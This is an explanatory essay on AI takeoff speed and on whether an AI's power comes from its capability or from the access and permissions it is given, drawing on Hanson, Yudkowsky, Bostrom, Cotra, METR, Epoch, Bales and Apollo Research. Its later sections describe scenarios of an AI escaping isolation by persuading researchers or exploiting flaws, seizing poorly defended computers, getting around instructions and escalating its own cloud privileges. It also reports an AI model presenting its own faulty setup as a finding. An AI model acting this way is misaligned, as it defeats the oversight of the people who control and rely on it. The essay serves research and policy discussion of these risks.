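# Fast or slow AI takeoff: does power belong to the model or to how it is deployed?

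## What the argument over takeoff speed is about

An AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the world accelerate sharply. Some forecasters expect this period to last days or months, others expect decades, and many expect nothing that would count as a takeoff. Much of the disagreement is over the technical question of how fast AI can improve AI, but part of it is over what "powerful" means. Some people think a sufficiently capable machine has power, or soon will, because of what it can do. Others think its power comes from the equipment and permissions that people give it.

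### One model in three settings

A modern AI product is built on a model, a very large network of numbers that a developer has trained on text and other data until it produces useful outputs. A model on its own is a file, and an AI system combines it with whatever makes it usable, such as written instructions, a record of earlier steps, and tools like a web browser or a program that runs code. Deployment means putting the model to use with a particular set of tools, permissions and users. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. It chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again.

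Suppose a developer makes three copies of one very capable model. The isolated copy runs on a computer with no network connection, where a few researchers test it. The engineer's copy answers questions for an engineer at an electricity company, who decides what to do with the answers. The grid copy operates a regional power grid. It receives readings from the substations and has permission to start generators and open circuit breakers without asking anybody. The three files are identical, so the copies have the same capability, meaning what each could do with suitable tools, time and instructions.

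Some of the usual terms for advanced AI fit some of these copies and not others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organization RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI or closely related concepts. It mostly uses AGI to mean systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, a standard all three copies could meet. It also lists "transformative AI", which means AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The isolated copy cannot be transformative while it stays isolated, however capable it is. A definition based on autonomous goal-pursuit might include the grid copy and exclude the engineer's, even though the models are identical.

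Forecasts vary widely with the choice of term. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Automating all labor requires deployment as well as capability, which may explain some of the 69-year gap, but probably not all of it, since answers to such surveys also shift with the wording of the question. Both dates now look late, but the gap still helps show how differently people treat a machine's ability to do a job and its actual use in that job.

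Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better. AI that merely helps with programming contributes a little to this loop, but the concern is about AI that does nearly all of the research.

### From Good to Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early,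 and that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first steps are hard to fault, but there is a gap between designing a better machine and having one. If the isolated copy met Good's definition, it could write a complete plan for its successor, and the plan would stay on the disk until one of the researchers decided to build the machine.

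The longest early argument about whether the loop would run away was a series of blog posts in late 2008 by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The posts fill most of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), "foom" being their word for very rapid self-improvement. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to privately use its tools to improve one another until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built early hypertext and showed the public the computer mouse in 1968. Engelbart wanted this kind of loop, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without displacing anyone. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and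 users.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what was new about an AI that rewrites its own algorithms. Such an AI changes the inventor itself, whereas humans invent better tools and methods with the same brain. He illustrated this with a bond. If the investor spends the interest, total returns grow linearly, y = m·t, where t is time and m is the rate of return. If the investor uses the interest to buy more bonds, growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, which gives the exponential curve y = e^(m·t). With a chain of such feedbacks inside one mind, Yudkowsky expected improvement either to peter out quickly or to accelerate sharply. He thought steady growth in between was unlikely because it would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

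Hanson was not persuaded by the mathematics. He argued that economies already contain dozens of factors that speed one another up, and that together they usually produce ordinary exponential growth. Anyone who models only two of these factors and omits diminishing returns can get a curve that goes to infinity. This seems a fair objection to the bond analogy, which shows that feedback matters but not how strong it is in AI. But the record of past economies cannot rule out stronger feedback in a machine that works on its own design.

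Hanson and Yudkowsky were sometimes measuring different things. Hanson estimated that an AI going from unimportant to world-conquering in about a week would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He expected some years of work up to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude from there to advanced nanotechnology, and said a foom lasting two years would support his argument just as well as one lasting a week. Hanson then explained that he was measuring total capacity to do things, something like economic product. The world has roughly ten billion people, so an AI able to take it over would need about ten orders of magnitude more capacity than one person. Yudkowsky meant the quality of thinking, and guessed that correcting the visible flaws in human thought would speed up the cognitive part of science a thousandfold. The isolated copy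 of the model has almost no capacity in Hanson's sense, even if the quality of its thinking may already be enormous.

Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to the question of power when they argued about factories. Hanson said that if manufacturing stays spread across many places, an AI will find it harder to build, undetected, the physical equipment it needs to take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with somewhat better social skills than a human could invent cover stories or offer bribes, and could order proteins from commercial laboratories. Hanson replied that this assumed an extreme level of intelligence, since a week-old machine with only a few mail-order proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry stronger than the rest of the world's. Neither had evidence that could settle the matter. In 2011 they debated in person whether the first movers in an intelligence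 explosion would dominate more of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Hanson argued that they would not, but allowed that there was some chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody should work on the problem.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave takeoff its standard definition in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from the first human-level general machine intelligence to a radically superintelligent machine. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These categories are rough, and a takeoff of three weeks fits none of them.

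Bostrom's reasoning rests on a simple ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to rise because a human-level machine would attract money and attention, and because the machine would at some point start to supply most of the effort, which Bostrom called crossover. Recalcitrance might fall, since a project could buy more hardware or let its machine read the whole internet. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

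Crossover is hard to reach. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google. If the company makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time and produce the next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that weak takes a very long time to matter. A commenter on the guide also doubted that cheap hardware and unread text would still be unused when a machine reached human level, because developers would have used them earlier. The commenter was right about the text, at least. Developers train their models on very large amounts of it from the start, and Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public human writing between 2026 and 2032. This removes one of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a sudden jump, but not the main one, which is that AI may come to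 do most of the research.

Bostrom measures takeoff as the time it takes to get from one level of intelligence to another. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, objects that both levels are hard to define, and that it is hard to say how "super" a superintelligence is without naming the feats it could achieve in the real world. Those feats require materials, machines and some means of directing them, so a definition that seems to concern only an AI's intelligence tends to involve its circumstances too.

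### Where the model is powerful

Power here means the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including against the wishes of others. The grid copy has it because it can black out a region. This power depends little on intelligence, since a crude program with the same permissions could open the same breakers by mistake.

The engineer's copy has whatever power the engineer gives it. That is fairly little if the engineer checks each answer against the manuals. But if the engineer has found the answers reliable for a year and now carries them out without checking them, the copy is close to operating the equipment, though nobody decided that it should.

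People disagree most about whether an isolated copy of a very capable model has any power. Those who trace power to deployment say that it has none until somebody connects it to something. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a comparatively normal technology, discussed this case with Ezra Klein in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Those who trace power to capability reply that the isolation might not last, because a sufficiently capable model might persuade one of the researchers to connect it, or find a flaw in the software around it. Everyday usage fits their view better. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicts "powerful AI", he is calling the AI itself powerful, whatever it is connected to.

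Now suppose the developer replaces all three copies overnight with a far more capable model and keeps every connection and permission the same. If power comes from deployment, the isolated copy is about as dangerous as before. The engineer gets better advice, and perhaps more persuasive bad advice. The grid may become safer because the new model makes fewer mistakes, or much more dangerous if the model has aims its operators don't share and can now pursue them unnoticed. So the same jump in capability can raise the danger, lower it or leave it almost unchanged.

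That result depends on holding the connections still, and the other side denies that they will hold still. A little notation helps to separate the two effects. Write P for power, C for capability, and A for access and authority together, meaning what a system can reach and what it is permitted to do. Nobody can measure these as single numbers, but if P depends on C and A, and A may itself depend on C, then

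dP/dC = ∂P/∂C + (∂P/∂A) × (dA/dC)

The term ∂P/∂C is the extra power a smarter model gets through the connections it already has. It is near zero for the isolated copy and may be large for the grid copy. The remaining product is the power a model gains because being smarter gets it more access. The dispute is mostly about dA/dC, the rate at which access grows with capability. People may connect a better model to more things, and a better model may also obtain connections that nobody meant to give it. If neither happens, or if people can prevent both, a jump in capability causes a jump in danger only where someone has already given the model control. If dA/dC is large and outside human control, the isolated copy is the one to worry about, because becoming smarter could get it the access it lacks.

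Takeoff speed matters here because permissions take time to change. Suppose a utility needs three months to test a new model and decide what the model may operate. The utility could do this many times if AI took ten years to go from human level to superintelligence, but it could not finish even once if that took a weekend. This is one reason forecasters who agree on when AGI will arrive still disagree about the risk. Cotra suspects that many people who are relaxed about extreme dangers expect AGI very early and a very slow takeoff after it, by which she means a slow transformation of the physical world.

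Takeoff itself also needs access, because a model cannot improve itself without computers to run on, its own code and permission to train a successor. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI running on a thousand processors improves itself so slowly that its planned changes will take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, and its progress speeds up. The scenario shows how a slow takeoff could suddenly become a fast one, but it assumes an internet connection. On an isolated computer, the same AI would have to find a way out first or wait the fifty years.

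As of late 2026, the strongest public models work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. These laboratories have therefore already given AI a good deal of work on their own computers, where a self-improvement loop would most naturally begin.

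## How takeoff speed is measured

Bostrom measured takeoff speed by how long machine intelligence takes to get from one level to another. Other forecasters measure the growth of the world economy or the pace of invention, so the same events can be fast by one measure and slow by another. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement among forecasters to such differences. They also found that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

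### Levels of capability

Takeoff speed can be measured as the time between an AI first reaching a lower level of capability and an AI first reaching a higher one. Bostrom's levels are hard to recognize. Tom Davidson chose more definite ones in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. In his report, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them.

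Davidson estimates the length of this interval from "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing used to train a model with the quality of the algorithms. In the simplest version, if E₂₀ and E₁₀₀ are the amounts that the two levels require, and effective compute multiplies by g every year, then the takeoff lasts

T = log(E₁₀₀ / E₂₀) / log(g)

years. Suppose the upper level needs 10,000 times as much as the lower one (an invented figure). If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the takeoff lasts four years. If AI speeds up research so much that it grows a hundredfold, the takeoff lasts two. An AI that could do a job counts here even if nobody has given it the job.

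### World output

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based only on economic output. According to AI Impacts, a group that studies questions about the future of AI, his test counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Takeoff is fast if output doubles in one year without first completing a four-year doubling.

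Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, since 1.19 to the fourth power is about 2. Doubling in one year takes growth of 100%. At 3% a year, which is closer to the world economy's usual rate, doubling takes about 23 years.

The discussion of *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, includes a simple model of when a takeoff counts as slow or fast on this test. Suppose AI can fully substitute for people, so total output is the sum of human and AI output. Human output is fixed at 1, and AI output starts at a and grows by a factor of g each year. The first one-year doubling begins when 1 + ga = 2(1 + a), or a = 1/(g − 2). If AI output triples every year, this happens when AI already produces as much as all humans do. Four years earlier it produced almost nothing, so with a little human growth, total output has just doubled over four years and the takeoff is slow.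 If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans. No four-year doubling has happened by then, so the takeoff is fast. The dividing line between slow and fast is roughly a tripling of AI output each year. The forecaster who worked the tripling case had once given a 30% chance to a fast takeoff on this test, and later raised it to 40–50%.

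Output is a useful measure because economists already track it, but it can lag behind AI's capabilities. A machine could seize control of the world's computers in an afternoon, before statisticians recorded any change in output.

### Physical technology

In February 2026, Cotra proposed another way to measure takeoff speed, based on progress in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. The unit is a year of progress at the average pace of roughly the last twenty years, when humans did the work. Cotra supposes that at some point in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many such years of progress the fields will then make in each calendar year.

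In the fast scenario, AI that automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly changes in that time, but the AI then needs only months, weeks or days to produce inventions that would have taken humans centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. In the slow scenario, AI still improves AI at an accelerating rate, but this also requires machines to automate the physical work of making chips and everything else AI runs on. Progress is more gradual, and signs of it appear in the physical world before AI can do all of science. Without a takeoff, automated science speeds up research modestly or just keeps it from slowing down.

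Cotra ascribes this last picture to most sceptics about extreme risks, including the many who expect AGI very early. A decade ago people argued mostly about when AGI would come, and agreement on an early date can now hide as much disagreement as there was then. Cotra adds that those with the very shortest timelines often mean something less demanding by "AGI". That makes their takeoff look longer than it would if they measured it from a more demanding level.

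The rate of progress strongly affects whether one actor can gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. If each calendar year brings one year of progress, a country six months ahead in AI has a half-year technological lead. At ten years of progress per calendar year, its lead is five years, and at 400 it is two centuries. This assumes that the country's factories can build what its AI designs, and that rivals don't steal the designs.

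### What "slow" means here

In these debates, a "slow" takeoff is still too fast for most people to ignore. On a path that only just passes Christiano's test as slow, output could double over four years and then double again in the fifth. The world economy would quadruple in five years, which would take about 47 years at 3% growth. Cotra's slow picture also goes from automated science to an unrecognizable world within a matter of years. People who expect this are "slow" only by comparison with people who expect it in weeks, and they may be just as alarmed. The extra years are still useful because they let governments and companies see some of the effects before the largest ones arrive.

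### Fast models in a slow world

Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of capability growth and the speed of diffusion as separate points of disagreement. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life. Growth and diffusion can each be fast or slow, which gives four combinations.

If capability growth and diffusion are both fast, a laboratory builds a superintelligence within months, and the rest of the world soon uses it or is ruled by it. If both are slow, AI resembles electricity, which took decades to change how people lived. If capability grows slowly but every improvement spreads immediately, no single model surprises anyone, yet firms and governments may give mediocre systems control over many things. If capability grows fast but diffusion is slow, a superintelligence exists but does very little. This is a larger version of the isolated copy of the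 model, and it raises the same dispute over whether the isolation would last.

Different ways of timing a takeoff can give very different results, as a hypothetical timeline shows. In it, a developer keeps its new model on its own computers for nearly three years. Governments then allow companies, cautiously at first, to use the model to run laboratories and factories.

| Date | Best model | World output | Progress in physical technology |
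|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | Matches the best human experts | Grows 3% a year | 1 year per calendar year |
| 9 March 2028 | Superintelligent | Grows 3% a year until the end of 2030 | 1 year per calendar year |
| 2031–2034 | Superintelligent | Grows 20% a year | 5 years per calendar year |
| 2035–2036 | Superintelligent | Grows 40% a year | 10 years per calendar year |
| 2037 | Superintelligent | Doubles within the year | 30 years per calendar year |

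This takeoff took eight days when measured by capability, which is fast even by Bostrom's standard. It is slow by Christiano's test, because output slightly more than doubled in the four years from 2031 to 2034, before the one-year doubling of 2037. Physical technology made 23 years of progress in the seven years from 2028 to 2034, which is much closer to Cotra's slow picture than to her fast one.

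A fast takeoff could also happen without a jump in any model's capability. Suppose models improve steadily from 2026 to 2036, but governments forbid companies to let AI run anything important. On 1 January 2037 they lift the ban, and output, which had been growing at 3% a year, doubles by December. This is unlikely, because it would require a large stock of idle robots and factories, but it would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though the only sudden change was in what people allowed the models to do.

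### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of capability growth comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as the 50% time horizon, the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to the models. The chance of success falls as the human time t rises, and METR fits a curve to it that can be written as

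P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where b sets how steeply the chance falls and H is the horizon. When t equals H, the chance is one half.

METR (2026) clarified in January that the horizon is the amount of continuous human labor a model can replace with a 50% success rate, and that models usually take much less time than a person when they succeed. People often mistake the horizon for the length of time a model can work on its own.

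Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at around 50 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. A 3.6-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about ten each year, compared with a little over three for a seven-month doubling time.

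METR had to change its tasks to keep measuring stronger models. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported in March that the models had nearly exhausted the old set. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks were long enough to distinguish between strong models. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

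METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the horizons. METR treated the human time for each task as exactly known, although some of the times were based on a few attempts or on a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included that uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

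Some doublings may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take a human 30 minutes are barely harder for an AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive, but it can't explain the recent progress, because the leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025.

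If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours in a little under two years, around September 2028. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would take until mid-2030. Either date would be earlier than most previous forecasts, but a model with a 2,000-hour horizon would still succeed only half the time on tasks of that length, and the tasks would have to be like the ones METR uses.

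The 27-hour figure is seriously limited because it is for tasks with checkable answers, which are the tasks developers can most easily train models on. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

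Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. This is good evidence against treating a time horizon as a forecast of what an employee can safely delegate. It is weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because Naam's comparison uses extrapolations from an index of benchmark scores, and real work differs from METR's tasks in many ways besides length.

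### Output and real work

The effect on the economy has so far been small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centers. He found that by the third quarter of 2026, building and equipping data centers had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three quarters of it went on imports, which do not add to American output. Including the accompanying rise in the stock market, the effect was about 0.6%.

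These are one-time increases in the level of output, whereas a four-year doubling needs 19% growth every year. They also leave out most of what Christiano's test is about, because Furman was estimating the effects of spending on AI and of investors' enthusiasm for it, and deliberately excluded productivity gains from using it. He thinks such gains may be starting to appear, but calls the signs debatable and not large. Four Federal Reserve economists came to a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably had older causes.

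One explanation is that the models are good enough but firms have been slow to use them, and another is that the models cannot yet do the work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the second. It gave models tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. Some of their failures were basic. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing to finish, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented this as a finding about the models.

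*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models, including newer versions. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but no model met the employee standard on any of the tasks. A score of 82% doesn't save 82% of the labor, because someone still has to find and fix the faults. Hong and colleagues had already argued that this may explain part of the delay in AI's economic effect, since people hand over a task only when the work is good enough to use. Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making, a task it dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If this is typical, smooth progress in the models could produce sudden changes in how much work people give them.

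Epoch's test is more informative than Furman's estimate for the argument about power. Epoch gave the models the tasks and the means to attempt them, so a lack of permission cannot explain the failures. Missing capability therefore explains some of the gap between a 27-hour horizon and a nearly unchanged economy, and only the rest of the gap could be evidence that power comes from deployment.

The small effect on output is not much of an argument against a fast takeoff either. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will have little economic effect until very late, while people who expect no takeoff think it will never have much. Only the slow-takeoff view predicts that AI will raise output enormously before the most extreme growth begins. Furman's figure is mild evidence that this isn't happening yet, but it could still happen in the next few years.

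### Three claims that people run together

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims, often treated as one, that make up what he calls the superintelligence perspective. The first is that recursive self-improvement will begin within a few years and dramatically speed up progress. The second is that this will quickly lead to superintelligence. The third is that the superintelligent systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

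METR's results bear mostly on the claim about self-improvement. Rapid progress on long software tasks supports it, while the useless evaluations and Epoch's botched experiment are reasons to doubt that models can yet choose and judge research on their own. METR's results are much less informative about superintelligence, because a time horizon rates a model by how long tasks take humans, so it can't cover tasks that no human can do. Output and physical technology are the right measures for the claim about transformation, which has the weakest evidence so far.

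Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks their best arguments concern only speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than enthusiasts expect, superintelligence more uneven and the transformation more gradual, yet all three could still happen. Sceptics have also underestimated AI capabilities before. In a 2022 tournament, a group of forecasters with proven records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025.

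Someone can consistently accept the claims about self-improvement and superintelligence but reject the claim about rapid transformation. They then have to explain what would keep a superintelligent system from changing much. The answer will depend on what the system can access, what it is allowed to do, and whether it can change its own access or permissions.

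## Capability, access, authority and power

A superintelligent system might change very little if it had no equipment, no permission to use the equipment, or nobody willing to carry out its plans. "Power" can mean having any of these, and some people also use it to mean intelligence, so two people can agree on every fact about an AI and still disagree about how powerful it is.

### Power over people and power to do things

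In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales starts with two notions of power from political theory. Power-over, which Bales traces to the political scientist Robert Dahl, is roughly the ability to get other people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Power-to, from the work of Hanna Pitkin and Peter Morriss, is the capacity to take a broad range of actions. A hermit with good tools and fertile land has a fair amount of power-to but no power over anyone.

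Bales also uses a broad notion of power from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, who writes about risks from AI. Carlsmith counts as power roughly anything that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of aims, such as money or control of computing or energy technology. This definition explains why some people expect AI systems to seek power. If something helps with almost any goal, a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire it. But Bales points out that this notion is a kind of power-to, and it doesn't by itself involve control over anyone.

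One party can gain power-to without another losing it. If a researcher cures a cancer, the researcher becomes rich and the patients live longer, so all of them can do more than before. Domination, Bales's term for illegitimate power over others, is different because somebody has to be dominated. The simplest argument from powerful AI to powerless humans depends on the mistaken assumption that all power works like domination. An AI could gain a great deal of power-to without taking any from people, so anyone who expects it to take some has to explain how.

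Bales suggests that an AI might want power over people because it can use their labour, or because people left to themselves might shut it down or build a rival. It might also gain power-to in ways that leave people with less of it, for example by taking land, energy and money that they need.

Bales describes three ways humans could lose power. The first is domination, in which others hold illegitimate power over them. A basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent doesn't dominate the players. The second is incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent lives for themselves, with food, shelter and friends. The third is disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Humans could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. In one of Bales's scenarios, they keep most of the Earth's resources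 and live well, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation in which humans have no say.

Bales finds that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment. Large-scale incapacitation or disenfranchisement becomes plausible mainly if some systems have goals that cover long periods and vast scales, pursue them without limit, and can overcome human resistance. By contrast, a system that only aims to advise on a share trade within the next minute has little reason to seize the world's resources. Disempowerment through domination also requires an AI strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to want their labour or fear their opposition. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and doubts that we can assume it exists. Even within it, trading with people might take fewer resources and be safer for the AI than using force.

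Bales thinks the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's assumptions hold, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. The claims he lists include that AI systems will be much more capable than humans at the relevant tasks, and that humans will voluntarily hand these systems substantial power. So the case for takeover, as Bales reconstructs it, draws on both the model's capability and the power people give it. Weighing the two claims requires a more exact distinction between what a model can do and what people allow it to do.

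### What a model could do in principle

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025), defines an AI system's capabilities as what it can do under ideal conditions, when someone has drawn out its best performance and supplied enough resources. The definition comes from Lee Sharkey and co-authors, who in 2023 distinguished what a system could do in principle from what it can do with the tools it has. People who forget this difference misread test results. A model may fail a programming test only because it had no way to run its code, and a model that passes every test may be harmless in a product that gives it no tools.

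*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The definition doesn't specify the setting in which the system tries. The isolated copy could also black out a region if it had the grid copy's controls, so a list of a model's capabilities can sound alarming even when the model isn't connected to anything. A model with both the ability and the controls to cause a blackout might still never do so, and the list also omits such tendencies in actual use, which Stix and colleagues call propensities.

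Google DeepMind's best-known attempt to define AGI is based only on what a system can do. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue that a system should count as AGI once it has shown that it can do the required tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them. If deployment were required, a law against deploying a system would stop it from being AGI. They rate performance against skilled adults: "competent" AI matches at least the 50th percentile, "expert" the 90th and "exceptional" the 99th, while "superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. They rate generality separately, so AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is classed as superhuman but narrow.

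Autonomy has its own scale in this scheme, from level 0, where a human does everything, through AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, to level 5, a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues say that greater capability makes the higher levels possible but does not determine which level people choose. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people might still drive by hand to learn, for enjoyment, or in weather the sensors can't handle.

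Here, a level of capability "unlocks" an arrangement if the arrangement is likely to succeed at that level, though people may well adopt it sooner. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to suit AI at the exceptional level or above. Companies now let agents do a good deal of work on their own, although no model in Epoch's November test met the standard for an ordinary employee on any task. People can therefore give AI more autonomy than its capability supports, or less.

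*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capability and its operating environment. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. This is a sensible way to design a product, but the level of autonomy isn't always chosen deliberately. An engineer who stops checking the model's answers, for instance, has drifted into the observer's role.

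### Access and authority

Stix and colleagues focus on three factors outside the model, because researchers don't agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or how strong they would have to be. The deployment context is the combination of a use and a setting. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army presents much less risk than one that helps the same army choose targets. Affordances are the resources and opportunities that let a system affect the world, such as an email account or an internet connection. Permissions are the authorisations to use them. A system may be able to read posts on a social media site but lack permission to publish any. It may also have permission to publish but no connection to the site, so it can't use that permission until somebody provides one.

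Here, "access" means a system's affordances, and "authority" mostly means its permissions. Authority also includes whose orders the system carries out and who carries out its orders. These relationships are easy to overlook when the system is software, but a model that can instruct a hundred employees can do a great deal even if its only tool is email.

The recommendations in the *Playbook* follow from these definitions. Before deploying a system, a company or government should ask whether a failure could spread quickly and do severe damage, as it could in critical infrastructure, the military or AI research. Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses whatever the benefits, including direct control of nuclear weapons. For other uses, somebody should consider what each affordance makes possible beyond the task, and the system should get only the affordances and permissions it needs. They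 also advise planning for future systems that persuade poorly informed users to grant more. They don't expect such limits to be enough in the long run, partly because a restricted system is less useful.

A developer can withhold a permission through an instruction or a technical restriction. Suppose a developer tells a system not to publish posts but leaves it logged in to an account that can publish. The system then has access without authority, and only its obedience prevents it from posting. If the account cannot publish, a disobedient system would have to find another account or a flaw in the site. A system that disobeys the instruction or gets around the restriction has acquired power that nobody granted it.

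Some kinds of access also lead to more access. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can create cloud computing accounts and manage credentials, which lets it allocate more resources to itself or raise its own privileges. Whoever approved that access may not have realized that the system could use it to gain more. It would be hard to say whether power gained this way was granted or acquired.

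Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, try to score an agent's power to affect its environment, which they call efficacy. The score depends on how much control the agent has and whether the environment is simulated, mediated (people have to act on the AI's output) or physical. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in any environment. For all others, the score amounts to 1 to 3 points for the degree of control, plus 0 for a simulated environment, 1 for a mediated one or 2 for a physical one. The same model can thus go from 1 to 5 without retraining. The grid copy would score close to the maximum. Even the isolated copy would score above 0, because researchers read its answers and may act on them.

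Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that these scores are only rough guides. Complete control of a simulation scores 3, the same as limited control of a physical machine, whether that machine is a toy or a dam.

They also mention a more exact measure called empowerment, which comes from a 2005 paper by Alexander Klyubin and co-authors. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what its sensors later register:

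Empowerment = max I(A; S)

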